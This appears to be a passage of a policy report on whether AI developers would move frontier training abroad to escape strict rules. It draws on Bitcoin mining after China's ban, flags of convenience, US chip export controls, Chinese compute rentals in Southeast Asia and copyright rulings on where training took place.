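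Trade may also respond eventually. Most of the trade studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed cover years when the European Union gave vulnerable industries free permits. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) followed French manufacturers until 2019. The share of carbon-regulated inputs, such as steel and cement, that the average manufacturer imported from outside the EU rose from 29.7% to 34% because of the EU's emissions trading system. The change became significant only in 2013, eight years after the system began. Manufacturers switched suppliers, so no steelworks had to move. The equivalent in AI would be a company in a strict country switching to a foreign developer's model.

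Strict rules do push some industry abroad, but the effect is modest. In *Are Developed Countries Outsourcing Pollution?*, Levinson (2023) found that the mix of goods rich countries import has shifted toward cleaner industries, the opposite of what would happen if polluting industries were moving abroad on a large scale. In *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated*, Saleem and Gozgor (2026) argue that cement and steel are too closely tied to infrastructure and local customers to relocate easily, so strict rules are more likely to delay investment or increase imports.

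One heavy industry did shift within a few years. In 2009 the United States tightened its air-quality standard for lead, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Exports of used batteries quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Featured Chart*. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that recycling plants in Mexico increased production and that babies born within two miles of them were less healthy. Because recycled metals are among the cheapest products to ship in the data of Ederington and colleagues, firms could send the batteries to plants in Mexico instead of moving their smelters there. A developer can send training data to a foreign data center even more cheaply.

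Pollution control cost American manufacturers only about 1% of what they spent on materials, and a factory owner can pay that and stay. Research on such costs is therefore a reasonable guide to how AI developers might respond to a safety test that costs money. It probably understates how strongly they would respond to an outright ban, because they could not pay to comply with one.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

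In June 2021 the Chinese government imposed an outright ban on a computing industry, Bitcoin mining. Miners use machines to guess at a number that meets certain conditions, and the first miner to find one receives new bitcoins. The network's total guesses per second, called the hashrate, measures how much mining capacity is running.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research center, estimates each country's share of bitcoin mining from data supplied by mining pools, which are groups of miners that share their rewards. The first three columns below come from two 2021 articles by Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* and *Geographic shift*, and the fourth comes from the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The last comes from Bitcoin Sistemi's *The Latest Bitcoin Mining Report Has Been Released!* and is not strictly comparable with the others.

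| Share of world hashrate | Sept. 2019 | April 2021 | Aug. 2021 | Jan. 2022 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% (declared) | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 2.1% |

World hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021 and had almost fully recovered by late December, which is very fast for an industry that fills warehouses with machines. Some of the recovery probably came from new equipment, though, so the Chinese machines probably moved more slowly than the recovery suggests. The American share rose partly because Chinese miners had disappeared from the total, but American capacity also grew by 63% between June and August. China's ban cannot explain the whole shift, since the country's share had already fallen by almost 30 points before the ban.

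Chinese Bitcoin miners were already used to moving. Every year, many took their machines from Xinjiang, where they used mainly coal power, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower during the rainy season. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% over the 2020 rainy season.

Kazakhstan was nearby and had plenty of energy, but it did not remain a haven for cryptocurrency miners for long. Repeated power cuts in late 2021 and an internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners to stop temporarily. The government then raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered operators. A country can be willing to host an industry but lack the electricity for it, and power shortages may make it less willing.

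The United States gained the most. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that miners chose states such as Georgia, Texas and Kentucky for their low-cost electricity, favorable laws and existing buildings with room for their machines. If the United States banned frontier training, AI developers would not have the destination that served the miners best.

Many miners never left China. China's reported share of Bitcoin mining jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22% in September, and nobody could have built that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers think miners had probably kept working and hidden their location with virtual private networks, which make internet traffic seem to come from somewhere else. Ireland and Germany each had a reported share of over 4% that August, even though there was little or no sign of real growth in mining there. The hidden miners used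 small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. By the end of October 2025, China was back in third place worldwide, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, as miners took advantage of cheap power and a boom in data-center construction.

Mining was easier to move and hide than AI training would be. Each guess is independent of the others, so a miner can split two hundred machines between barns in two provinces and earn as much as with all of them in one hall. A miner who unplugs a machine for a month loses that month's income but no accumulated work. A hundred AI chips in a barn would be little use in a frontier training run, because the chips in such a run must work together.

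The miners also owned their machines and could sell them second-hand or ship them to any country with a power supply. AI developers often can't do this, because they rent their chips or would need an export license to ship them. The Bitcoin case shows that a ban can push billions of dollars' worth of computing equipment across borders within months, but only when the owners are free to move it.

### Ships that change flags

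A large container ship can cost more than $100 million, yet its owner can change the law that applies to it by filing papers. On the high seas, a ship is mainly subject to the law of its flag state, the country where it is registered. Open registries accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions. According to BusinessDay, owners use them for lower taxes and fees and more flexible regulations.

The ten largest open registries hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* by the German shipping institute ISL. This only approximates the share of tonnage registered outside the owner's country, because some ships in open registries have local owners and some foreign-owned ships use other registries. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands alone account for 45% of capacity, according to United Nations trade body figures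 reproduced in WorldPorts' *UNCTAD*. Greek owners have more capacity than any other country's, 16.4% of the world total according to Marina Civil's *UNCTAD*. But ISL counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag, compared with about 5,400 under Liberia's.

Shipowners who register abroad still have to meet some of the standards of the strict countries where they trade, because port authorities can inspect a foreign ship and detain it if it is unsafe. The International Chamber of Shipping, a trade association, rates flag states on 19 criteria, including the results of port inspections. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reported that the five largest open registers each had at most one possible weakness in the latest ratings.

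Shipowners can register a ship in one country and operate it elsewhere because ships spend much of their time outside any country's territory, whereas a data center stays in its host country.

### What predicts a move

The size of an investment doesn't by itself predict well whether an industry will move. How much the owner would have to leave behind matters more. A cement maker cannot sell a kiln to someone on another continent for close to what it cost, whereas the Bitcoin miners could take or sell most of what they had bought. An AI data center falls between the two, because its owner could move or sell the servers but not the buildings and power lines.

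Needing a single large site also makes it slower to move. A miner can ship a few machines at a time and keep earning from the rest, but an AI developer gains little until the new site has enough connected chips for the whole training run. Renting makes moving easier, as hosting sites did for miners, if someone has a large enough block of chips to rent out.

The need for skilled staff seems to keep industries from moving less than one might expect. Ederington and colleagues found no significant evidence that industries whose firms cluster together, often to share workers and knowledge, respond less to regulation. This is weak evidence because they measured only each industry's geographic concentration. Staff are probably even less of an obstacle for AI training, since researchers can work remotely.

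When changing an asset's registration is enough to escape a rule, none of these obstacles matters, and owners of even the most expensive assets can escape within days. Changing registration would not help against a rule on AI training itself.

A ban on certain frontier runs would therefore probably leave existing data centers where they are, doing permitted work, while new investment gradually went elsewhere. A developer determined to do a forbidden run could move much sooner by renting chips in an existing data center abroad. But it would need hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, and far fewer landlords can offer that than can house a few racks of cryptocurrency mining machines.

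## Can control of advanced chips keep training out of a permissive state?

Anyone who wants to rent out hundreds of thousands of AI chips has to buy them first, and only a few companies can supply them. Nvidia, in California, designs most AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC also makes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use. It prints the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply many of the other tools in the factories.

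If one of these companies drops a customer, the customer has few other suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (early 2025) describes how the United States has used this dependence against China, cutting it off from the ultraviolet machines and later from the memory.

A fertility clinic has no such supplier, and its tools also serve ordinary treatments that nobody wants to stop. AI chips have many uses too, but most computer users don't need them, so a government can restrict them without restricting laptops and office servers. That separation may not last. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, Lennart Heim pointed out that ordinary chips keep improving and that a high-end Apple processor might one day exceed a limit meant for data centers.

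### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires, according to a presidential document in the Federal Register (2026). Its control over AI chips comes from the American technology in other countries' factories, and from a law that applies wherever that technology is used.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to some goods made abroad, even if they never pass through the United States. It applies if the maker used certain American technology or software, or made the item in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. TSMC's factories contain American tools, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia can need a license from the US government. A seller that ships without one risks fines and the loss of American supplies.

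The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that issues these licenses, extended the idea in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to Rhodium Group, one provision can apply to a chipmaking tool made anywhere in the world if the tool contains a single American chip.

Medical regulators have no rule like this. If they had one, the FDA could have claimed authority over any embryo that a clinic in Guadalajara made with an American microscope.

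The rule works best when other governments cooperate, which they do only partly. As of early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands restricted spare parts and upgrades for advanced chipmaking machines in China, but they refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already there.

### From the 2022 controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They required licenses to send advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a variant that stayed within the limits. A year after the first controls, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover the H800, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply.

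The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Since November 17, 2023, it has required exporters to get a license to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips are going to Singapore.

A Chinese company can easily set up a subsidiary in Singapore, but the ownership test stopped it from using one to buy chips. The test did not restrict renting them. The bureau had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 for a data center in Malaysia could therefore still lawfully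 rent one there, and some did.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement by country. Eighteen close allies could receive unlimited chips, most of the world could receive a limited number, and China and other countries under arms embargoes could receive none.

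Heim explained how the middle group would get its chips. Orders below about 1,700 H100s needed little more than a notice to the bureau. Larger orders needed a license and counted toward a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s. A company that wanted to build more could apply to become a "validated end user", which required it to meet security standards and account for its chips twice a year. Large American cloud companies could get a single approval for many countries, but, according to Rhodium Group, they had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States.

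The rule also covered the unpublished weights of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could send these weights to the embargoed countries. Elsewhere abroad, only companies from the United States or the 18 allies could store them, and only in data centers with strict security.

The bureau's rule came closer than any other American law has to deciding where frontier training may happen. The bureau wrote that it wanted the large clusters of chips needed for training to be in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse. The cap would have slowed a determined host country but not stopped it. With 50,000 H100s, a country could have repeated the Grok 4 run in about seven months. A run ten times as large, closer to the frontier of late 2026, would have taken more than five years.

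The rule would have done little to hold back a developer from a friendly country. Any of the 18 allies could have become a permissive state for AI safety without losing access to chips, because the bureau sorted countries by the risk that chips or weights would reach China. It wrote that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) expected the rule to disrupt projects in Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Middle East but perhaps not to reduce the total number of chips sold, because American cloud companies and the allied countries would take up much of the demand.

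### A year without enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it. In writing the rule, the Biden administration had moved the 2023 ownership test for the most powerful chips into the same section as the new worldwide license requirement. Once the bureau stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could not easily tell whether the ownership test still applied. An analysis on Mondaq describes confusion across the industry.

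The Bureau of Industry and Security answered a year later, on May 31, 2026, that the ownership test had applied all along (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). By then Chinese companies may have bought many chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reported a claim that the number was in the hundreds of thousands, which is uncertain because nobody has published a count. If the claim is right, a misunderstanding of the rule let these companies acquire hardware on the scale of the first phase of Stargate UAE. The guidance also let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had.

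In the meantime, the bureau had loosened the rules for China itself. Until January 2026 it presumed it would refuse licenses for chips such as the Nvidia H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The exporter must show that shipments of a chip to China will not exceed half the number shipped to American customers or delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

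The bureau kept its old presumption of refusal for chips going to Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese developer therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur. This difference would make little sense in a rule meant to prevent dangerous training, because the same chips could train the same model in either city.

### The rule of November 2026

The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which means it applies at once while the public has 60 days to comment. It has four main parts.

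The most important control is an end-use rule on renting out chips. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Suppose a firm in Norway orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent them all to a developer from Beijing. The seller needs a license, even though Norway is a close ally and the chips will never leave it. If the firm finds its Chinese customer only after the chips arrive, it must get a license itself before providing the service. The bureau decides applications case by case, and it exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

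*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the bureau tried to prevent workarounds. Data centers count as one if their operator has networked them to share work as a single unit. The rule still covers a foreign-made server if it contains American chips. Data centers that already serve customers covered by the rule have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reported that Nvidia had warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits.

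The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers chips unusually likely to be passed on to others. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need one. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), they must file monthly reports instead. Many other countries, including most of the Gulf, remain under older license requirements, though a separate July 2026 rule covers the Emirates.

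The third part concerns factories. A permissive state that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and order them from TSMC. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required chip factories to presume that certain advanced designs are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country that needs a license.

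The bureau formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the national caps and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. An American developer that trains a model in Texas can now send the weights to most countries without the license the Diffusion Rule would have required. Export controls therefore do very little to prevent the easiest kind of move, in which only the weights go abroad.

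The bureau also threatened host states directly. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with measures such as import restrictions and new license requirements for chips. Panama's health ministry faced no such threat when it ignored reports about stem-cell clinics.

### How low the threshold is

The renting control applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, a figure that both law firms take from the rule. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore:

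12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The January 2026 rule allows a rough check, because it places the H200 below a TPP of 21,000, and the H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates at the same speed. At a TPP of 21,000 per chip, the threshold would be 571 chips, so it must be more than 571 H100s.

On Epoch AI's figures, 760 H100-equivalents and their share of a building would cost about $23 million. An ordinary mid-sized company could afford that. A frontier site is hundreds or thousands of times larger:

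| Capacity | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold | Time to repeat the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 760 | 1 | 37 years |
| Diffusion Rule's national cap | 50,000 | 66 | 7 months |
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 | 107 | 4 months |
| Stargate UAE, first phase (projected) | 253,000 | 330 | 40 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 | 2,000 | 1 week |

The times assume that every site uses its chips as efficiently as xAI did, which is generous to Horinger.

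A Chinese developer could not evade this threshold by splitting a frontier training run across small data centers. It would need more than 130 data centers to assemble 100,000 H100s in lots of 760, and if it linked them closely enough to train one model, they would probably count as one. The threshold is based on computing power rather than the number of chips, so it doesn't loosen when Nvidia releases a faster chip.

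The low limit covers a lot of work unrelated to frontier training. A government that cared only about frontier training could set the limit 50 times as high, at 38,000 H100s, and still cover any site able to repeat the Grok 4 run within nine months. The rule would then apply to very few landlords.

### Smuggling and weak enforcement

Some chips reach buyers who are not supposed to have them. Smugglers can use front companies, false paperwork and resale through third countries, and American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. The largest recent estimate, from SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be more power than all of Stargate UAE should have in 2028. The estimate deserves some caution because the summary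 does not explain how SemiAnalysis reached it, but even a tenth of that amount would be a serious failure of the controls.

Smuggled chips are less useful for a frontier run than one might expect from their total number, because they arrive in separate lots for separate buyers. A developer needs tens of thousands of them in one place, with matching network equipment and someone to repair them later. Zhang's team had to get only one embryo across a border, but a smuggler supplying a training run has to get many shipments across, and each one gives officials another chance to notice.

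They have few people to watch for this. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, told ChinaTalk that checking every data center without knowing where the chips are was like looking for a needle in a haystack. Mayer Brown (2026) reported that the bureau was due to receive at least $10 million in new enforcement money. On the figures above, $10 million is roughly the price of 330 H100-equivalents and the space to house them. The Diffusion Rule would have made the search easier by requiring regular counts. Heim also described a technical check in which computers at known locations send a signal to a chip and use the delay in its reply to work out the farthest away it could be.

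Once the chips are installed, the bureau's main threat is to cut off future supplies. This should work well on a cloud company that plans to operate for years and will need new chips in most of them. It works less well on a developer or host state that wants only one forbidden model. The first phase in Abu Dhabi could repeat the Grok 4 run in 40 days, less than half the 90 days that the November rule gives existing data centers to get a license.

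### Huawei as another supplier

A permissive state might avoid American-controlled chips by buying from Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, got around the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines by printing circuits in several passes with an older kind of light, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. The Financial Times had reported that about 40% of the Ascend chips on SMIC's production line worked, up from 20% a year earlier. Huawei also relied on Korean memory chips that it had stockpiled before the United States restricted them in December 2024.

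Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, but the sites it has built give some idea. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about an eighth of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers, was using at the end of 2025. Huawei could already do a training run as large as Grok 4's there. If its chips worked together as well as Nvidia's, that run would take about four months, and one ten times as large would take three and a half years. American controls have kept China's hardware behind the frontier, but they can't stop China from training models that would have been at the frontier in mid-2025.

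That capacity is in China, where Chinese developers compete for it. Rhodium Group described an American expectation that SMIC would struggle to meet demand at home and that Huawei would have few chips left to sell abroad. A third country hoping to host a frontier training run on Ascend chips would have to persuade Huawei, and probably the Chinese government, to release tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For now, Huawei's chips make China a possible host for large runs but do much less for other countries. This could change within a few years if SMIC's output grows quickly.

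### Rules that change with governments

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government required a license for AI chips everywhere, declined to enforce the requirement, allowed some sales to China and then restricted Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, credits the text of the latest rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to the bureau's own staff.

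A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a developer that starts building abroad under one policy may well open under another. It might gamble that a strict rule will not last. But the uncertainty also discourages investment in countries that could lose their chip supply at short notice. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled in the roughly two weeks since the November rule. Cloud companies seem to be taking the rule seriously for now.

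### What American developers may still do

If Congress banned a certain kind of frontier training in the United States, the November rule would not stop an American developer from doing it in Malaysia instead. Because the developer is headquartered in the United States, its supplier would need to file reports but would not need a license. In Norway, no license requirement would apply in the first place. None of the current rules depends on whether a model is safe, because their purpose is to keep computing power from China and other rivals.

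Chip controls do discourage one kind of move. A developer that moved its legal seat to Brazil to escape American safety law would lose the exclusion for American companies and would need a license for every advanced chip it sent there.

The government could use the same export controls for safety. A training run above a certain size that lacks a required approval would trigger the license requirement, instead of a Chinese customer as now. The foreign direct product rule would extend that requirement to data centers abroad. The bureau already justifies its controls partly by the risk that advanced AI could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, so a safety condition would not be a large legal change.

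Enforcing it would be harder. An exporter can usually look up where a customer is headquartered, but it can't tell from an order for chips what the customer will train on them two years later. The bureau would need continuing information from the data center, such as records of tenants and large jobs, and a permissive host might not let anyone collect it. In that case, the bureau could refuse to license the chips. That would work for most countries, since a frontier run needs new hardware in quantities that only Nvidia and a few others can supply.

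All of this assumes that the United States is one of the strict countries. If the European Union banned a kind of training and the United States allowed it, Europe could not withhold Nvidia's chips from data centers in Texas or Tennessee. The Dutch government could in theory stop ASML from selling or servicing its machines, but that would take years to reduce the supply of AI chips and would not affect the millions already running. The United States is the country best able to keep frontier training out of a permissive state, and most of that training now happens there.

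## Have AI developers already trained abroad to get round a rule?

Chinese AI companies that could not import the best American chips have rented them in other countries, and the US government says at least one of them trained its models that way. Copyright law may have given other developers a reason to train abroad. Manus, a Chinese company, closed its offices in China and moved its legal seat to Singapore.

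### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese startup Moonshot AI of training its models on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get round American export controls. He also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's best model, which means training on that model's answers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. It comes close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic and surpasses them in some respects, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (华尔街见闻), an August 2026 article from the Chinese business magazine Caijing.

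If Kratsios is right, a developer near the frontier has already trained abroad because of a rule at home or elsewhere. But the evidence is thin. It is a post on X by an official whose government was about to tighten the rules, and the article doesn't give the number of chips. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that China's progress came from self-reliance and openness, and that it opposed turning technology and trade into political weapons. In the remarks quoted in the article, the ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand.

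Several people in the data-center business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies besides Moonshot had settled on a compromise known as "train abroad, infer at home". These companies run training, which needs the most compute, in foreign data centers and answer users' queries from data centers in China. Another person in the industry had spent the past year or two helping Chinese companies inspect sites in Southeast Asia.

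ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seems to be the largest tenant. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero reports in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Bridge and DayOne, two landlords tied to China mainly through ByteDance, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Thailand approved a TikTok project worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) this year, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, that would pay for about 650 megawatts of AI data center, but ByteDance may use much of the project to store and recommend videos. The cloud units of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei have also opened sites in Thailand for AI services, but this doesn't show that anyone trains models there.

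The best estimate of how much computing power China rents abroad comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Garcia Herrero cites its estimate that the rented share is 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027. About two-thirds of the overseas rental demand is for Southeast Asia, so the region may supply around 15% of the computing power China uses.

Garcia Herrero also estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for 32% of the data-center capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. The range is wide because landlords don't publish who their tenants are.

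It is unclear how much of this capacity goes to training. Yicai Global quotes a data-center expert who says that Chinese internet companies built in the region partly to serve local online shoppers and partly to get round the chip ban. It also quotes a chip-industry insider who doubts that the region could use all the tokens its data centers generate if they stopped serving China. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so this suggests that some of the data centers also run inference for China, which doesn't fit well with "train abroad, infer at home". The 23% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of China's compute that goes to training abroad.

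### Why renting was legal

Customers in China could use the chips without bringing them into the country. A data center in Thailand or Malaysia could lawfully import the chips and rent them out over the internet, because American officials did not count such rentals as exports.

Caijing's article lists three things that would still have broken American law: renting controlled chips without a license while on a US sanctions list, hiding the real customer behind a shell company, and smuggling the chips into China. A developer that avoided all three faced little legal risk.

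It also had many independent data-center operators to rent from. Garcia Herrero reports that technology companies built 48% of the operating data-center capacity in the United States for themselves, but only 16% in Southeast Asia, where independent operators rent out the rest. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to a Structure Research survey cited by 华尔街见闻. Not all of this capacity holds advanced AI chips, but the growth shows how quickly a willing host can add room for them.

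Host governments encouraged the boom with supportive policies. According to Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, part of the region's appeal was that it professed to be neutral and eager to do business with both Washington and Beijing. These countries had no reason to think of themselves as havens from regulation, because the rule was American, the chips had arrived legally, and the tenants were breaking no local law.

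The US government took four years to act after introducing its first chip controls in October 2022. Nvidia's accounts showed the growth for much of that time. Sales billed to Singapore rose from about 15% of the company's revenue at the end of 2023 to about 22%, though more than 99% of that equipment went elsewhere. Nvidia said that billing addresses can differ from delivery addresses and denied that chips were being diverted to China.

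In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat accessing chips over the internet like exporting them. The bill was still pending in the Senate in August. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security had begun investigating the rentals, and many people in the industry thought Kratsios's post had prompted the investigation. The bureau issued its rule on renting in November, less than four months after the post.

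### The first weeks of the November rule

The bureau stated its purpose, writing that the restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The effects so far are mostly on new capacity. An industry insider told Yicai Global on November 28 that Nvidia had notified partners, including Dell and Supermicro, of a temporary halt in server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. When a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients tried to extend its loans, the lenders delayed, citing due diligence.

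The 90-day grace period for existing data centers ends around February 17, 2027, so a Chinese developer with a training run under way in Johor can lawfully finish it by then. The trade truce between the United States and China ends on January 10, and Garcia Herrero expects the rule's future to depend on talks before that date. It is too early to say whether Chinese developers will leave. Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, and whether American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants give up.

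Chinese developers would gain little by moving on to another country, as the oldest stem-cell business in Panama had done, because the renting rule applies worldwide. Garcia Herrero notes that it could also cover ByteDance's data centers in Finland.

Chinese companies training abroad could instead train at home on Chinese chips. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading ones, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100. Replacing 100,000 H100s would therefore take about 220,000 to 400,000 of them, before counting any losses from connecting so many more chips. A senior industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese internet companies would build with domestic servers next year, even if it was slower and earned less, because none of them dares fall behind.

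### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright law mostly applies country by country. If copying pictures to train a model is illegal in one country, a developer might escape liability there by doing the copying in another.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the English courts in 2023. It alleged that Stability had copied millions of its pictures without permission to train Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. Stability is an English company, and some of its developers worked in the United Kingdom. But Stability trained the model on a cluster outside the country, rented from Amazon, according to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

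Getty abandoned its main claim shortly before closing arguments in June 2025 because it accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, as the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records. The judge, Joanna Smith, wrote in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) that Getty might be able to bring such a case in the country where the training happened. The English courts have therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted pictures without permission is lawful. McDonagh (2026), in *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law*, concludes that AI companies can train their models outside the United Kingdom without being subject to its copyright law.

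Getty also challenged the distribution of the finished model in the United Kingdom. British law restricts businesses from importing an "infringing copy" of a work, and an article made abroad can count as one if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. This helps stop pirate publishers from printing books abroad and shipping them in. Getty argued that the restriction covered Stable Diffusion's weights because Stability had made them available for download in the United Kingdom.

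The judge agreed that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and both sides' experts agreed that the weights did not store Getty's pictures, so that claim failed as well. Getty won only a trademark claim over a few generated images that bore its watermarks.

In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same judge allowed Getty in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", calling it a new point of law on which reasonable lawyers might differ. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). If Getty won, a developer could train abroad but could not safely bring the weights into the United Kingdom.

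The case shows that the place of training can decide a lawsuit, but it is weaker evidence that developers choose the place for that reason. Stability may not have considered British copyright law. Startups routinely rent computing from Amazon, and Stability said it used the cluster to promote open-source models.

A German court has since gone much further. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the Munich regional court decided it could judge training done in the United States because German law gives collecting societies a right to sue at home. It then applied American copyright law to the training and found that Suno had infringed it, having got round YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs. The court also contradicted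 the English judge by finding that the model had memorized songs and so contained copies of them in Germany, much as a compressed music file does.

The court judged the training by the law of the place where it happened, so a developer could still benefit from training in a country with permissive copyright law. But if the model contains copies of copyrighted works, the developer can face liability for offering it in Germany, even if it trained the model elsewhere.

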